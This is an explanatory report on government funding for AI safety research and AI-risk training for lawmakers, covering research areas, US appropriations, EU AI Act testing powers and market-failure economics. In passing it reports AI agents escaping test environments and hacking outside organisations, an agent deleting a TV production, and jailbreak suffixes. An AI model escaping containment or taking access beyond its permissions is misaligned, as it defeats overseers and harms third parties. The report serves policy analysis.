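# Public funding for AI safety research and AI risk training for lawmakers and officials

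## What is being proposed?

The proposal calls on governments to do two things while they are still working out how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). The first is to fund research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through error, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The second is to teach legislators, legislative staff and civil servants about the risks of AI. Neither measure makes AI systems safer immediately, but supporters expect both to help later by giving the people who write and enforce policy better evidence, better tools and a better understanding of the subject.

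### Frontier models and what can go wrong with them

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers create a model by running a learning procedure on enormous amounts of text and other data. (This is called "model training" and is unrelated to the training of officials.) "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a medical question, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Because the definition of "frontier" is relative, a grant or law aimed at frontier models covers different systems from one year to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became a frontier model in September 2026, when, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, it was much more capable than earlier models and also harder to monitor. It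 will no longer count as one when better models replace it.

Companies increasingly run these models as agents, meaning software that takes a goal and works through the steps itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) with more than 100 other experts, is the nearest thing to an official account of the dangers. Governments commissioned the series at a summit at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The report groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy, which safety research, as the term is used here, mostly doesn't cover. Malfunctions include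 both ordinary accidents and loss of control, which are worth separating.

An accident is an unintended failure, such as invented information, broken code or bad medical advice. In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the entire final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work disappeared. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, which draws on the international report, agents make such accidents worse because they act with less supervision, so people have less chance to step in before the damage happens.

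Misuse occurs when a user wants something harmful and the system does it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included a network of fake dating apps built to defraud people, as well as surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is. There is even less evidence about biological and chemical weapons. Inside Privacy reports that the international experts remain quite uncertain how much AI raises the real-world risk, because making such weapons involves practical difficulties that a chatbot does not remove.

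Loss of control means that an AI system operates beyond anyone's control and that regaining control may be very difficult. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls this a hypothesised risk in its summary of the same report. The extreme version is still hypothetical, but a smaller one happened in July 2026. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got out of the closed environment where the company was testing it, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike the television agent in the Swedish case, which misused access it already had, OpenAI's agent gained access that its makers had tried to deny it.

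### What safety researchers work on

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) maps the field in some detail, with chapters on assessing risk and on building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems. Readers need to know about only five kinds of work to follow an argument about budgets.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The best-known technique is learning from human feedback. People compare two of a model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This works well enough that chatbots depend on it. But it rewards answers that raters like, which may not be true or safe, and much alignment research is about this problem.

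Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers located a pattern of internal activity in one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model began mentioning the bridge in answers about other things. This showed that the pattern influenced the model's behaviour and did not merely accompany it.

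Evaluation measures what a model can do and what it tends to do, preferably before release. To learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, an evaluator can give it practice targets with planted flaws and count how many it gets into. The tests can be dangerous. OpenAI's agent escaped during a security test, and the Singapore document devotes a section to secure infrastructure for evaluations.

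Robustness research is the study of whether a system keeps behaving properly when its input is strange or hostile. In 2023, American researchers used an automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that could be added to the end of a forbidden request to get several leading chatbots to comply.

Security protects the system itself from thieves and saboteurs. A frontier model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, catalogued 38 ways of attacking weights.

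These research areas overlap. For example, alignment work trains a chatbot to refuse to help a fraudster, and robustness work keeps it refusing when the fraudster tries to trick it.

### What each part asks a government to do

A legislature funds research by setting money aside for an agency to spend. The agency can award grants to universities and other outside groups, or employ its own scientists, as AI safety institutes do. These government bodies test advanced models and do or fund research on their risks. An agency can also supply computing power. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot programme that began in 2024, gives researchers and students shared access to computing, data and tools that few universities could afford alone.

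Experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a fairly typical case for public funding in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), which they sent to the White House. They credited private investment, which reached $109.1 billion in the United States in 2024, with driving AI research, but argued that commercial incentives leave some research underfunded. They wanted federal money to go to research that is foundational, that informs policy or helps carry it out, or that there is no commercial reason to do or publish. Their list included biotechnology as well as robustness, interpretability and ways of measuring highly capable systems, which shows how easily a request for safety funding can be part of a larger request for AI funding.

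Training needs a curriculum, teachers, and time from lawmakers and officials, who have little to spare. It can range from an afternoon briefing to a course that civil servants must pass. It is easily confused with other education policies, such as the bills a House of Representatives committee approved in June 2026, which would expand AI education and workforce programmes and support AI literacy in schools. Those programmes would teach students and workers, and would not directly help a senator understand an evaluation result.

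Regulation imposes legal requirements on AI developers. For example, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. The two-part proposal would bind only those who accept a grant and, if a course is compulsory, the officials who must attend it.

Testing AI models can be either research or regulation. It is research when companies volunteer their models to a government institute, but regulation when a statute forces them to hand the models over, even if the same scientists run the same tests. This is one reason people can agree that a government testing centre should exist but disagree about what it should be allowed to demand.

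### Authorising money and appropriating it

In the United States, a news story about "funding" might mean a sum that Congress has authorised or one that it has appropriated, and only the second is money an agency can spend. Saturno (2023) explains the difference in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. An authorisation is a law that establishes or continues an agency or programme and defines what it may do. It often names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation is a law that lets the agency commit money and make payments from the Treasury, usually for one year. Some laws do both at once, including those for most big entitlement programmes, but research spending generally takes two steps, an authorisation and then an appropriation.

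Congress does not have to appropriate the full sum in an authorisation, or any of it. The sum gives the committees that write spending bills "guidance", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* page, and under House rules it can act as a ceiling. The ceiling is procedural, so Congress can waive it. Congress can also appropriate money for a programme whose authorisation has run out.

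Funding figures for the main American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, vary widely. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all, but the only money Congress had actually appropriated was up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, describes fiscal 2027 funding levels as unsettled,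 with stopgap funding due to expire on December 11.

(The centre's name is a further trap. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It is the same body throughout.)

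### Who has asked for this, and who objects

Both ideas reached Congress in earnest in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI a public subject, along with calls for regulation. In May of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In July the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged the same subcommittee to support more safety research, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked it for funding for research on how to test AI systems and for rules that would use that research. That October Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on governments and companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research of all kinds.

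Congress passed a law in 2022 ordering AI training for federal purchasing staff, and in May 2023 Senators Gary Peters and Mike Braun introduced a bill to extend training to federal managers. Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums at which company heads, academics and campaigners informally briefed senators.

Political concern about AI grew after the incidents of summer 2026. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Within days Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a bipartisan briefing for senators on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Twenty-six members of the House, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. Its founders plan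 to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers, and to equip members who are not on the relevant committees, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. This is close to the training half of the proposal, but it is voluntary and the caucus also plans to push legislation.

Research funding has broad support, and backing it has so far required little of lawmakers. Obernolte and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the science committee, both want more of it. The committee voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent.

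The sceptics include the president. Donald Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, has said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, dismissed AI companies' safety claims in September. Anyone who thinks the danger is invented has little reason to fund research on it or train officials about it. But Johnson objects to rules, and a lawmaker could fully agree with him and still vote to fund the research.

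Others want Congress to act now instead of preparing. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Even OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements by September, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). After the November elections, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

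Few of these people object to research or briefings as such. Sanders, for example, organised a briefing and announced a ban within the same fortnight. Some critics do object that a government can fund studies and hold courses instead of regulating, and call that action. The bills in Congress give some support to this worry but don't settle it. A draft framework from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would write the testing centre and the research resource into law and add safety provisions for frontier models, but it would also override many of the AI laws that states have passed.

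## How are research and training supposed to lead to better policy later?

Safety research improves policy only if a researcher learns something useful and somebody in government understands it, wants to use it and has the power to do so. The case for the proposal rests on roughly eight ways research or training might lead to better policy, four for each. One can fail while others work, but each depends on a condition that may not hold.

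### What research could supply

A law can tell developers to keep their models from causing serious harm, but inspectors can't enforce it without an agreed way to tell whether a model is dangerous. Drink-driving laws had the same problem until police had a breath test and a legal limit to compare the reading with. Research on evaluation could produce a similar test for AI laws to refer to. This approach fails if the test measures the wrong thing, or if models improve so fast that they all get full marks by the time the law takes effect.

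Research can also make compliance cheaper. Suppose a law requires developers to check whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network, and the only way to check is for a team of specialists to spend two months trying. Developers will oppose the law, and small ones may be unable to obey it. If researchers build an automated test that gives nearly as good an answer in a day, developers have less reason to object. But a tool that works on a small model in a university laboratory may not work on a frontier model, in which case compliance would cost as much as before.

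A government that wants to run its own tests of AI systems needs people who know how. Research grants pay doctoral students and young scientists, which enlarges the pool of experts years before any agency advertises a job. AI companies recruit from the same pool, so whether the government gets any of these experts depends on what it pays and how long it takes to hire.

Finally, research might produce facts that rival parties accept. Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that sell them. A sceptic such as David Sacks, who dismissed the companies' safety claims in September, might find similar claims harder to dismiss if they came from scientists with no financial stake in the models. This won't help if he distrusts the scientists too, or if the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for economic growth.

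### What training could supply

Hopsø and Svanæs write in *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians* that lawmakers who know little about AI may miss things that need governing, worry about things that don't, and be easily persuaded by well-resourced opponents of regulation. Well-resourced supporters can presumably persuade them easily too. Training should help lawmakers question testimony. When a company says that its model passed a safety test, a lawmaker who knows a little about testing can ask who chose the test, how many attempts the testers made and whether they tried the model with its safeguards switched off. These questions help only if the witness has to answer and the lawmaker wants to know, and some lawmakers use hearings mainly to seek publicity.

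Training is also supposed to help officials draft laws more precisely. A law about models that a company "places on the market" may not cover a model the company uses only internally, and a drafter who knows how developers work will notice the gap. However, the person who took the course may not write the law, and negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague on purpose because they couldn't agree on a clear one.

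An official who understands AI agents might also notice a problem early, for example by seeing that an accident at one company could happen at a hospital or tax office. This only helps if someone more senior listens. In a crisis, officials have no time to learn the basics. If an agent has broken into outside computers, they need to find out within hours whether it still has access, whether anyone has copied the model's weights and who can shut it down. Training won't help much if the official has since changed jobs or has no legal power to give orders.

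### How much a fact is worth

As a numerical example of the benefit of knowing more, suppose a legislature has to decide how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The loss is the square of the distance between the legislature's choice and the right level, so a mistake twice as large does four times the harm.

With no information, the legislature's best choice is 0.5. Its error could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so its expected loss is 0.5²/3, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. Suppose a study then shows which half of the scale contains the right level. The legislature picks the middle of that half, 0.25 or 0.75. Its error is now at most 0.25, and its expected loss is 0.25²/3, which is 1/48 or about 0.021. That one fact removes three quarters of the expected loss. The reduction, 1/16, is the value of information, which measures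 how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the legislature learns the fact before making it. A second study, showing which quarter of the scale is right, would be worth only 1/64. The first facts are worth the most, which favours research on questions where governments know almost nothing.

This assumes that the study is right. If it is right only 60% of the time and the legislature takes it at face value, the expected loss rises to about 0.121, which is worse than ignoring the study. In this example, a study has to be right more than three quarters of the time before trusting it blindly is better than ignoring it. But a legislature that knows how unreliable the study is can move only slightly, to 0.45 or 0.55, and bring its expected loss down to 0.081, which is slightly better than ignoring the study.

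Advisers can also have aims of their own. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) models this problem in a legislature, and its account became known as the informational theory of legislatures. Members vote on laws without knowing exactly what effects they will have. A committee can spend time and effort to find out. It then proposes a bill, and the full chamber has to guess from the bill what the committee knows.

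Suppose the committee would like the rule to be 0.1 stricter than the chamber would want if it had the same knowledge. If the chamber believed whatever number the committee gave, the committee would add 0.1 to it. The chamber would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the committee would add more, and so on. No exact number is believable. Under Gilligan and Krehbiel's formula, the committee can credibly convey only whether the right level is below or above 0.3, and the chamber then picks 0.15 or 0.65. The committee has no reason to lie about this much. When the right level is exactly 0.3 it would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. (The message "below 0.3" is the more precise of the two, which makes sense, since a hawk who recommends leniency is worth listening to.)

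The chamber's expected loss is now about 0.031. The general formula is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where b is the gap between what the two sides want (here 0.1) and N is the number of different messages the chamber can believe (here 2). Once b reaches 0.25, N falls to 1 and the chamber learns nothing, however expert the committee is. The same logic should apply to a company that testifies about its own product, which gives a legislature a reason to want knowledge that doesn't come from companies.

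Gilligan and Krehbiel also found that committees often learn too little. In this example, the committee and the chamber each gain about 0.052 when the committee acquires expertise, for a combined gain of 0.105. The committee bears the whole cost, so it won't acquire the expertise if the cost is 0.07, even though the combined gain is larger. A government could fix this by paying for the committee's training. Gilligan and Krehbiel's solution was for the chamber to give up its right to amend the committee's bills, which makes expertise more rewarding. The theory has some empirical support. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) found in a laboratory experiment that even biased advisers improved a legislature's decisions, and *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) found supporting patterns in US House votes.

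### Why prepare before anyone is ready to act?

The informational theory leaves out timing, which the American political scientist John Kingdon addressed in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three largely separate processes: problems gain and lose attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood and the people in office change. Occasionally the three come together, often after a disaster or an election, and a government can briefly do what was impossible a year earlier. Kingdon called this a policy window. Lawmakers in a hurry use proposals that already exist, so specialists have to develop them beforehand.

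The summer of 2026 looks like such a window. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in July, and by September senators were arranging briefings and announcing bills. Anyone who wanted to make testing compulsory then had to use tests that already existed. Research that began in response will be ready for a later window, if it is still relevant to the models of that time.

Kingdon was explaining which ideas governments adopt, and those ideas aren't necessarily good. A policy window helps a lobbyist with a draft bill ready as much as a scientist with a new test. Having more proposals ready may not help lawmakers and their staff if they can't tell which ones are useful.

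### The European Commission's power to test models

*Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, depends on nearly all of these steps. Since August 2, 2026, it has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself through its AI Office. The office can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a developer is obeying the Act when the information it has requested is not enough. The Act uses the term "systemic risks" more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report* does. According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), the term includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

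For this to work, good tests must exist. *Article 55* requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Until there are official European standards, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared that code with six sets of public test questions then in common use, using an AI model to sort the 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a set were about a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. None were about evading human oversight, self-replication or doing AI research autonomously, which are the abilities that matter most for loss of control. The study covered only six sets and left out purely technical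 tests such as coding, but a regulator in 2025 could not have relied on well-known public tests to investigate loss of control.

The cost of a test matters legally as well as politically. EU law requires the Commission's demands to be proportionate, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the AI Office, explain what that means for testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. A test must give the regulator enough information about the risk to be worth running, so it should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the danger being tested and scientifically rigorous. The Commission also can't insist on a burdensome test if a lighter one is just as informative.

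HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which pieces of code contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous, but success is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to what security professionals do and takes more work to set up. CyberGym has many more flaws, of more varied kinds, and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with the cheap test and require the others only if a model does well or there are other warning signs. Research that made CyberGym cheaper would let the Commission justify using it more often. However, Mougan and colleagues say that regulators still lack a scientific method for weighing what a test reveals against the burden it imposes.

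The office also needs people. In mid-2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, gave a slower timetable, with about 40 new posts during 2027 on top of the 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

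Some of the EU AI Office's hires show how public and academic research is supposed to produce experts who can then work inside a regulator. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has had difficulty filling senior posts, but it also names recruits to the safety unit from Oxford and from Britain's government-run AI Security Institute. Two of them, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, later helped write the proportionality paper.

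Staff need enough technical knowledge to decide what kind of access to a model to request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions when it demands access. It can ask to send the model questions through an ordinary software connection, or it can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model and the ability to inspect and alter the system's internal state while it runs. An official who asks only for the software connection can see how the model answers but can't look inside it. The Commission can also tell a developer to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluation, but its staff have to know that this might matter.

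Officials must also be able to judge what companies tell them. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer, both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Training should make this sort of questioning possible, although the office's technical specialists may not have needed a course to do it.

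The Act also has an early-warning system. In June the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert that lets the AI Office request documents and evaluate a model, according to the guide *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The agents had already escaped by then, so the meeting was too late to give early warning of those incidents, but it could help warn of future ones.

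The rule's weakest point may turn out to be its drafting. Article 55 tells developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that it is not clear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt it. A better-informed drafter might have foreseen the problem,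 or the drafters may have wanted a broad exemption for research.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. It must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. Both require a quick technical judgement, probably from incomplete evidence and against the objections of a company that knows its model far better than the Commission does.

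In early December the Commission was still reading the companies' replies. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", and Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The case therefore illustrates what the power requires, but it is too early to tell whether the power makes anyone safer.

### Why each part may need the other

In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal tried to explain why some companies profit from outside research and others don't. They argued that people need related knowledge before they can recognise that a new finding is valuable, take it in and apply it, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A company's own research therefore helps it use research done elsewhere. The evidence came from manufacturers, but the idea applies fairly naturally to governments.

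Research may not help officials who lack the training to use it. Suppose researchers invent a way to detect deception from a model's internal activity, and the method requires access to the model's weights. If the officials who write the access request don't know that, they may ask only to send the model questions, and they won't be able to use the method. Training is also limited without research. An official can learn a great deal about loss of control and still find, as Prandi and colleagues did, that the standard tests contain no questions about it.

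The dependence is weaker in a specialist agency, which can hire people who already have the knowledge, as the AI Office has mostly done. A legislature can't choose its members that way. Lawmakers can hire expert staff, but they still have to decide which experts to believe, and the 60% study shows how serious a mistake there can be. Training therefore seems to matter more for lawmakers and generalist officials than for the people who run the tests. It also has to be repeated, because research may take years to produce a usable result. An official who takes a course in 2026 will have forgotten much of it by 2030, and the models will have changed.

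## Why would too little safety research be done without public money?

AI companies already do a good deal of safety research, so anyone arguing for public money has to explain what the companies would leave undone. The usual explanation is a market failure. A developer pays the whole cost of its safety research but gets only part of the benefit, so it does less than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The premises are that the results help rivals, the costs are fixed and come early, and much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on outsiders.

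### Why a profitable company might not pay

In economics, a "spillover" is the part of an activity's benefit that goes to people who didn't pay for it. Suppose that a better test for deception in AI models would cost $10 million to develop, and that each of five developers could use it to save $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, twice the test's cost. But a developer that paid for it alone would spend $10 million to save $4 million, so none of them pays for it.

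The five developers could split the cost. If each pays 2, each gains 2. If one refuses, the other four can pay 2.5 each and still gain 1.5, while the one that refused gains 4. If a second refuses, the remaining three pay about 3.33 each and gain about 0.67. If a third refuses, the test is no longer worth funding, because it costs 10 and the remaining two would save only 8 between them. Three developers could therefore fund the test, but each of the five would rather be one of the two that pay nothing, and they may all wait for the others.

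AI developers have tried to fund safety research together. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, set up a safety research fund of more than $10 million. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the donation platform Manifund, the fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

A government can solve the problem by paying the 10 itself, but it should first check that the problem exists. If one developer is so large that the test is worth 12 to it alone, that developer will pay for it without help, and a grant would buy nothing new.

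The second premise is that a company has to pay to develop the test before it sells anything. Development costs 10 whether the company has a thousand customers or a million. When more competitors share a market, each has fewer sales over which to recover that cost. Reviewing economic theory, Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition can push safety research below the efficient level when costs are fixed and spillovers are large. The real-world evidence is thin. The economists Farber and Martin found in 1986 that firms in concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted them.

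Finally, a company has a strong reason to prevent accidents that drive its customers away, but a weaker one to prevent harm to anyone else. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, the developer loses only what a court orders it to pay and any business it loses because its reputation is damaged. Suppose the deception test would also prevent 30 in damage to the public. Its total value would rise to 50, but each developer would still gain only 4.

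Legal liability could make developers count some of that 30, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet or Microsoft could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that insurers could cover, but that many AI startups could not. Even so, Trout doubts that this is the main problem, because Sam Altman and Elon Musk would probably not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout thinks the race for customers matters more, and it rewards some kinds of safety research much more than others.

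### Safety that customers will pay for

Public money is least needed for safety research that makes products more reliable, because companies can sell that reliability. Chatbots that invent facts annoy their users and put off cautious buyers such as banks, so a developer that solved the problem would take business from its rivals. Safety research on learning from human feedback, the technique described earlier, also improves the product, and companies have refined the technique extensively.

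Companies can earn much less from preventing a rare catastrophe, because customers can't tell whether a model has a one in a thousand or a one in ten thousand chance of helping somebody start an epidemic. A startup that must raise its revenue this year gains little by preventing an accident that may never happen.

Trout argues that companies neglect such risks, citing news reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. In one survey, 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer chose the strongest answer, "much more", when the question gave biased decisions as an example of a safety problem. Trout takes this to mean that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research. The survey is suggestive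 but not very strong evidence, since researchers give up nothing by saying that a field deserves more attention.

Companies also differ a lot in how much effort they put into safety. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades general safety practices rather than research budgets. But these companies compete in much the same market, so market incentives can't fully explain their very different grades. What founders and employees believe presumably matters too. Even if some companies are careful, the least careful one can still harm outsiders.

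Trout's preferred remedy is compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that the AI companies own together. The insurer would profit from any research that reduced claims, whichever company used it, so the spillovers would mostly disappear. American car insurers already fund a joint institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the article.)

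But an insurer wouldn't pay for speculative work on entirely new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its customers' existing products. Many experts think such work may be necessary, and the field is young enough that basic discoveries are likely. Trout therefore calls public grants "essential" even with compulsory insurance.

### When competition makes products safer

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) is more optimistic about competition. In this mathematical model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

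The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider and decides how much further safety training to do with its own data and how much to sell. Accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation. The provider bears none of these costs, but it can charge more for a safer model. An agency's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training, b is the part of the cost that training can reduce, and β determines how quickly that part falls. More training always lowers the cost, but each addition lowers it by less than the one before.

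An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Taking them raises its own profit but not the industry's, so agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. In Tsoy's formulas, an agency's incentive to cut its accident costs is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.33. If β is 1 and the agencies do some training of their own, they have about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit, but still about 3% less than would be best for the industry and consumers together.

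However, adding more agencies can reduce safety, because each one sells less and so gains less from a safer chatbot. Trout describes much the same effect.

The provider's incentives are worse because its training helps every agency, but it negotiates with each one separately and gets only part of the gain. Suppose it gets half, charges a flat subscription, and has to do four times as much training to double the benefit to the agencies. It then does only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies make up the shortfall, each paying separately for work the provider could have done once. If the agencies do no training of their own, the shortfall remains and the chatbots can end up less safe.

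Tsoy then compares ways of raising investment. Government audits against a minimum standard raise safety investment unless companies already meet the standard. Larger fines for accidents also raise it. Neither needs much public money, but both reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to stop using AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at the taxpayer's expense, although the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. However, if the agencies already do their own safety training, subsidising the provider mostly replaces their work, whereas subsidising the agencies increases the total.

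This comparison doesn't favour subsidies for everyday safety problems, since rules can achieve much the same thing more cheaply. But Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly, which is optimistic because regulators still lack good tests for some dangers. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, and its subsidies pay a company to improve its own product, not to produce findings that others can use.

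*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers racing to build a powerful technology that could cause a catastrophe. They divide their computing power between performance and safety. A disaster hurts all of them, but each considers only its own loss when deciding how much to put into safety. If safety gets harder quickly enough as performance rises, a modest computing subsidy for one developer makes a disaster more likely, because the developer puts too much of the extra computing power into performance. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely, because the favoured developer gets far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. Few governments would want to pay for that, or to choose the winner. It seems safer to fund safety research directly than to subsidise a company's computing and rely on it to spend the savings well.

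### Is safety research a public good?

A public good, such as clean air, is something that isn't diminished when someone uses it and that others can't easily be kept from using. Markets tend to supply too little of these goods because people can enjoy them without paying. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues find in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that only some parts of AI safety fit the definition.

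The inputs to safety research, such as computing power and scientists, are not public goods. Computing power used for one experiment can't be used for another at the same time, and a scientist who joins Google is not available to a university. Findings come closer, since five developers can use the same test as easily as one. But a company can keep a finding secret, at least for a while. That makes the finding a "club good", like a satellite network that can serve many users but whose owner controls access. Blomquist and colleagues expect most safety findings to spread eventually, partly because AI researchers have traditionally published their work freely. The clearest public good is the lower risk. If research makes an AI-assisted epidemic less likely, everyone is safer, including people who paid nothing.

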